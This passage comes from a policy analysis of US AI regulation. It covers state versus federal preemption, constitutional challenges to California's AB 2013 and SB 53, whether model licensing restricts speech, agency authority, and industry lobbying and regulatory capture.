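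States aren't ideal places to test AI rules, because we learn little from nearly identical laws and nobody can compare results when the same few companies follow all of them. But Congress has been slow, and a bad federal rule would be hard to repeal. A federal minimum that states can exceed looks like the best arrangement, especially if states agree to accept the federal incident report in place of a separate state one. Somebody would have to decide which law is "more protective", which isn't always obvious. A state law might cover more kinds of incident than the federal one but give companies 15 days to report instead of three. Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time.

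### Can a state make developers publish what they know?

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued days before the law took effect, arguing that it would take the company's trade secrets without compensation and violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its claimed secrets too generally. The ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

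Older cases suggest how far a state can go in forcing companies to disclose trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's safety data could be its property, but that disclosure wasn't a taking if the company had submitted the data knowing the government might disclose it. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. A state law is therefore less likely to be struck down if it lets developers redact real trade secrets from what they publish, as SB 53 does, and requires them to give the full version only to officials.

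The speech argument is harder to predict. Courts usually let governments require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product. But in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could similarly argue that "this model poses a low risk of helping with a biological weapon" is an opinion. California would answer that it is asking about a dangerous product, not about the company's views on lawful speech. That answer seems strong enough to save most of SB 53, but courts would probably strike down a rule that told developers what conclusion to publish.

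### Does a licence restrict speech?

American appeals courts have held that computer source code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. One of those cases, decided in 2000, concerned a professor who wanted to publish encryption software online. The argument for protecting model weights is weaker, since nobody can learn what the author thinks by reading billions of numbers. A model's answers are much more like ordinary speech, but the judge in the Character.AI case left open whether they are protected speech.

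Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function and not its message. The same reasoning could support a licence that depended on a model's ability to hack computers. American courts would almost certainly reject a licence that depended on the model's political answers, as China's partly does.

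The form of a licence also affects whether it is constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A true frontier licence puts that burden on the developer, who has to prove that its model is safe. If courts treated publishing an open-weight model like showing a film, such a licence would be very hard to defend. A waiting period after which officials had to sue to block the release would be much easier to defend. The problem is smaller for a permit to run hacking agents inside a company's own data centre, because that is mostly conduct rather than speech.

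### Can California regulate the whole country?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. Opponents of state AI laws often rely on this rule. The main obstacle to their argument is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's restrictions on pork sales.

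California banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians import almost all their pork, so the cost fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the law. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it controls conduct in other states, but they split five to four over whether the farmers could continue with a narrower claim about excessive burdens.

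SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats local and outside companies alike, many of the companies it burdens are Californian, and complying costs little. A challenger would have a better case against a state that regulated training and testing by a company with no staff, computers or customers there.

Congress faces limits too, because it can't give orders to state legislatures. In 2018 the Supreme Court applied that rule to strike down a federal law that ordered states not to legalize sports betting. A federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties. The FRONTIER Act probably meets this test because it would protect developers from state obligations while giving them federal ones. A moratorium on state laws that gave developers no federal obligations would have been easier to challenge.

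### How far can agencies go without Congress?

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado's governor had signed a law replacing the act seven weeks earlier. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

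EPIC is probably right in practice. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that a federal agency can't displace state law unless Congress has given it the power to do so. A policy statement also isn't a binding rule, so a judge could disagree with it.

Courts also expect clear authority from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used this principle, the "major questions" doctrine, against a climate rule for power plants. In February 2026 it held that a 1977 emergency powers law didn't let the president impose tariffs. A developer facing another order like the June letter could argue that Congress gave the Commerce Department control over exports, not over whether Americans may use an American model. The government would reply that courts should defer to it on national security, and it might win.

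A statute would mostly remove the problem. The FRONTIER Act expressly gives officials power to set framework requirements and suspend models. Congress must also give an agency some guiding principle, but that test is easy to pass, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 when it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme run partly by a private company. Licensed verifiers should also survive a legal challenge, since they would advise and report while officials kept the power to punish.

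### Money and public opinion

Most Americans want AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. In a Pew survey published that year, 58% worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. But AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, according to Smith, and politicians can more easily ignore a majority that votes on other issues.

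The companies follow the issue more closely. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, on many subjects besides AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state AI regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars more into its own groups for state races.

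On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The campaign for regulation therefore also gets a lot of its money from a company the rules would cover.

This money doesn't always decide the outcome. Many technology investors supported the 2025 moratorium, but it got only one vote in the Senate. The money may have more influence over details that few voters hear about, such as whether a company must report an incident that injured nobody.

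### What the developers want from Congress

ARI counts Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the developers that have published blueprints for federal legislation. Each would gain something from its own proposals.

- **OpenAI**, under its plan for federal testing, would get an official evaluation to show customers, a deadline that protects it from delay, and a part in designing the tests.
- **Anthropic**, under its plan to limit an agency to listed violations, would be much better protected from another letter like the one in June. Strict rules would also cost it less than they cost competitors that do less safety work.
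- **Google** asked the White House in 2025 to support preemption of state laws on frontier models, and argued that the businesses using a model are often better placed to manage its risks. That would help a company that sells models to a huge number of businesses in every state.

A proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be good policy. Anthropic's demand for written limits on emergency powers is sensible whoever benefits, and the compulsory testing OpenAI supports would leave the public better off than no testing. The omissions are more useful to examine. OpenAI's proposal does not include a power to block releases, and Anthropic's does not include a power to act on dangers that only officials have found.

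### Is it capture or ordinary lobbying?

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening people to achieve regulatory capture, and safety groups make similar accusations against OpenAI and Meta. Publishing a proposal, hiring lobbyists and funding candidates are ordinary advocacy, even when the sums are unpleasantly large. Evidence of capture has to concern what officials do, such as giving a company secret access that its critics don't get, adopting its wording against their own experts' advice, or going easy on it and later taking jobs there.

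By that standard, the public record contains warning signs of capture but no proof. Developers have seen the White House's model-testing framework and the public hasn't, and that kind of unequal access makes capture possible. Under industry pressure, politicians also dropped audits from the RAISE Act and shortened the review window in the June executive order, but they may have found the companies' arguments persuasive.

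Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic is weaker. The company did ask for rules that might burden smaller competitors, but a government it had captured would not have taken its models offline or tried to ban it from defence work, as the administration did.

European legislators faced similar pressure to simplify their rules, and in 2026 they agreed to postpone part of the AI Act. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring take effect in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices take effect in August 2028. The delay doesn't apply to frontier developers' duties.
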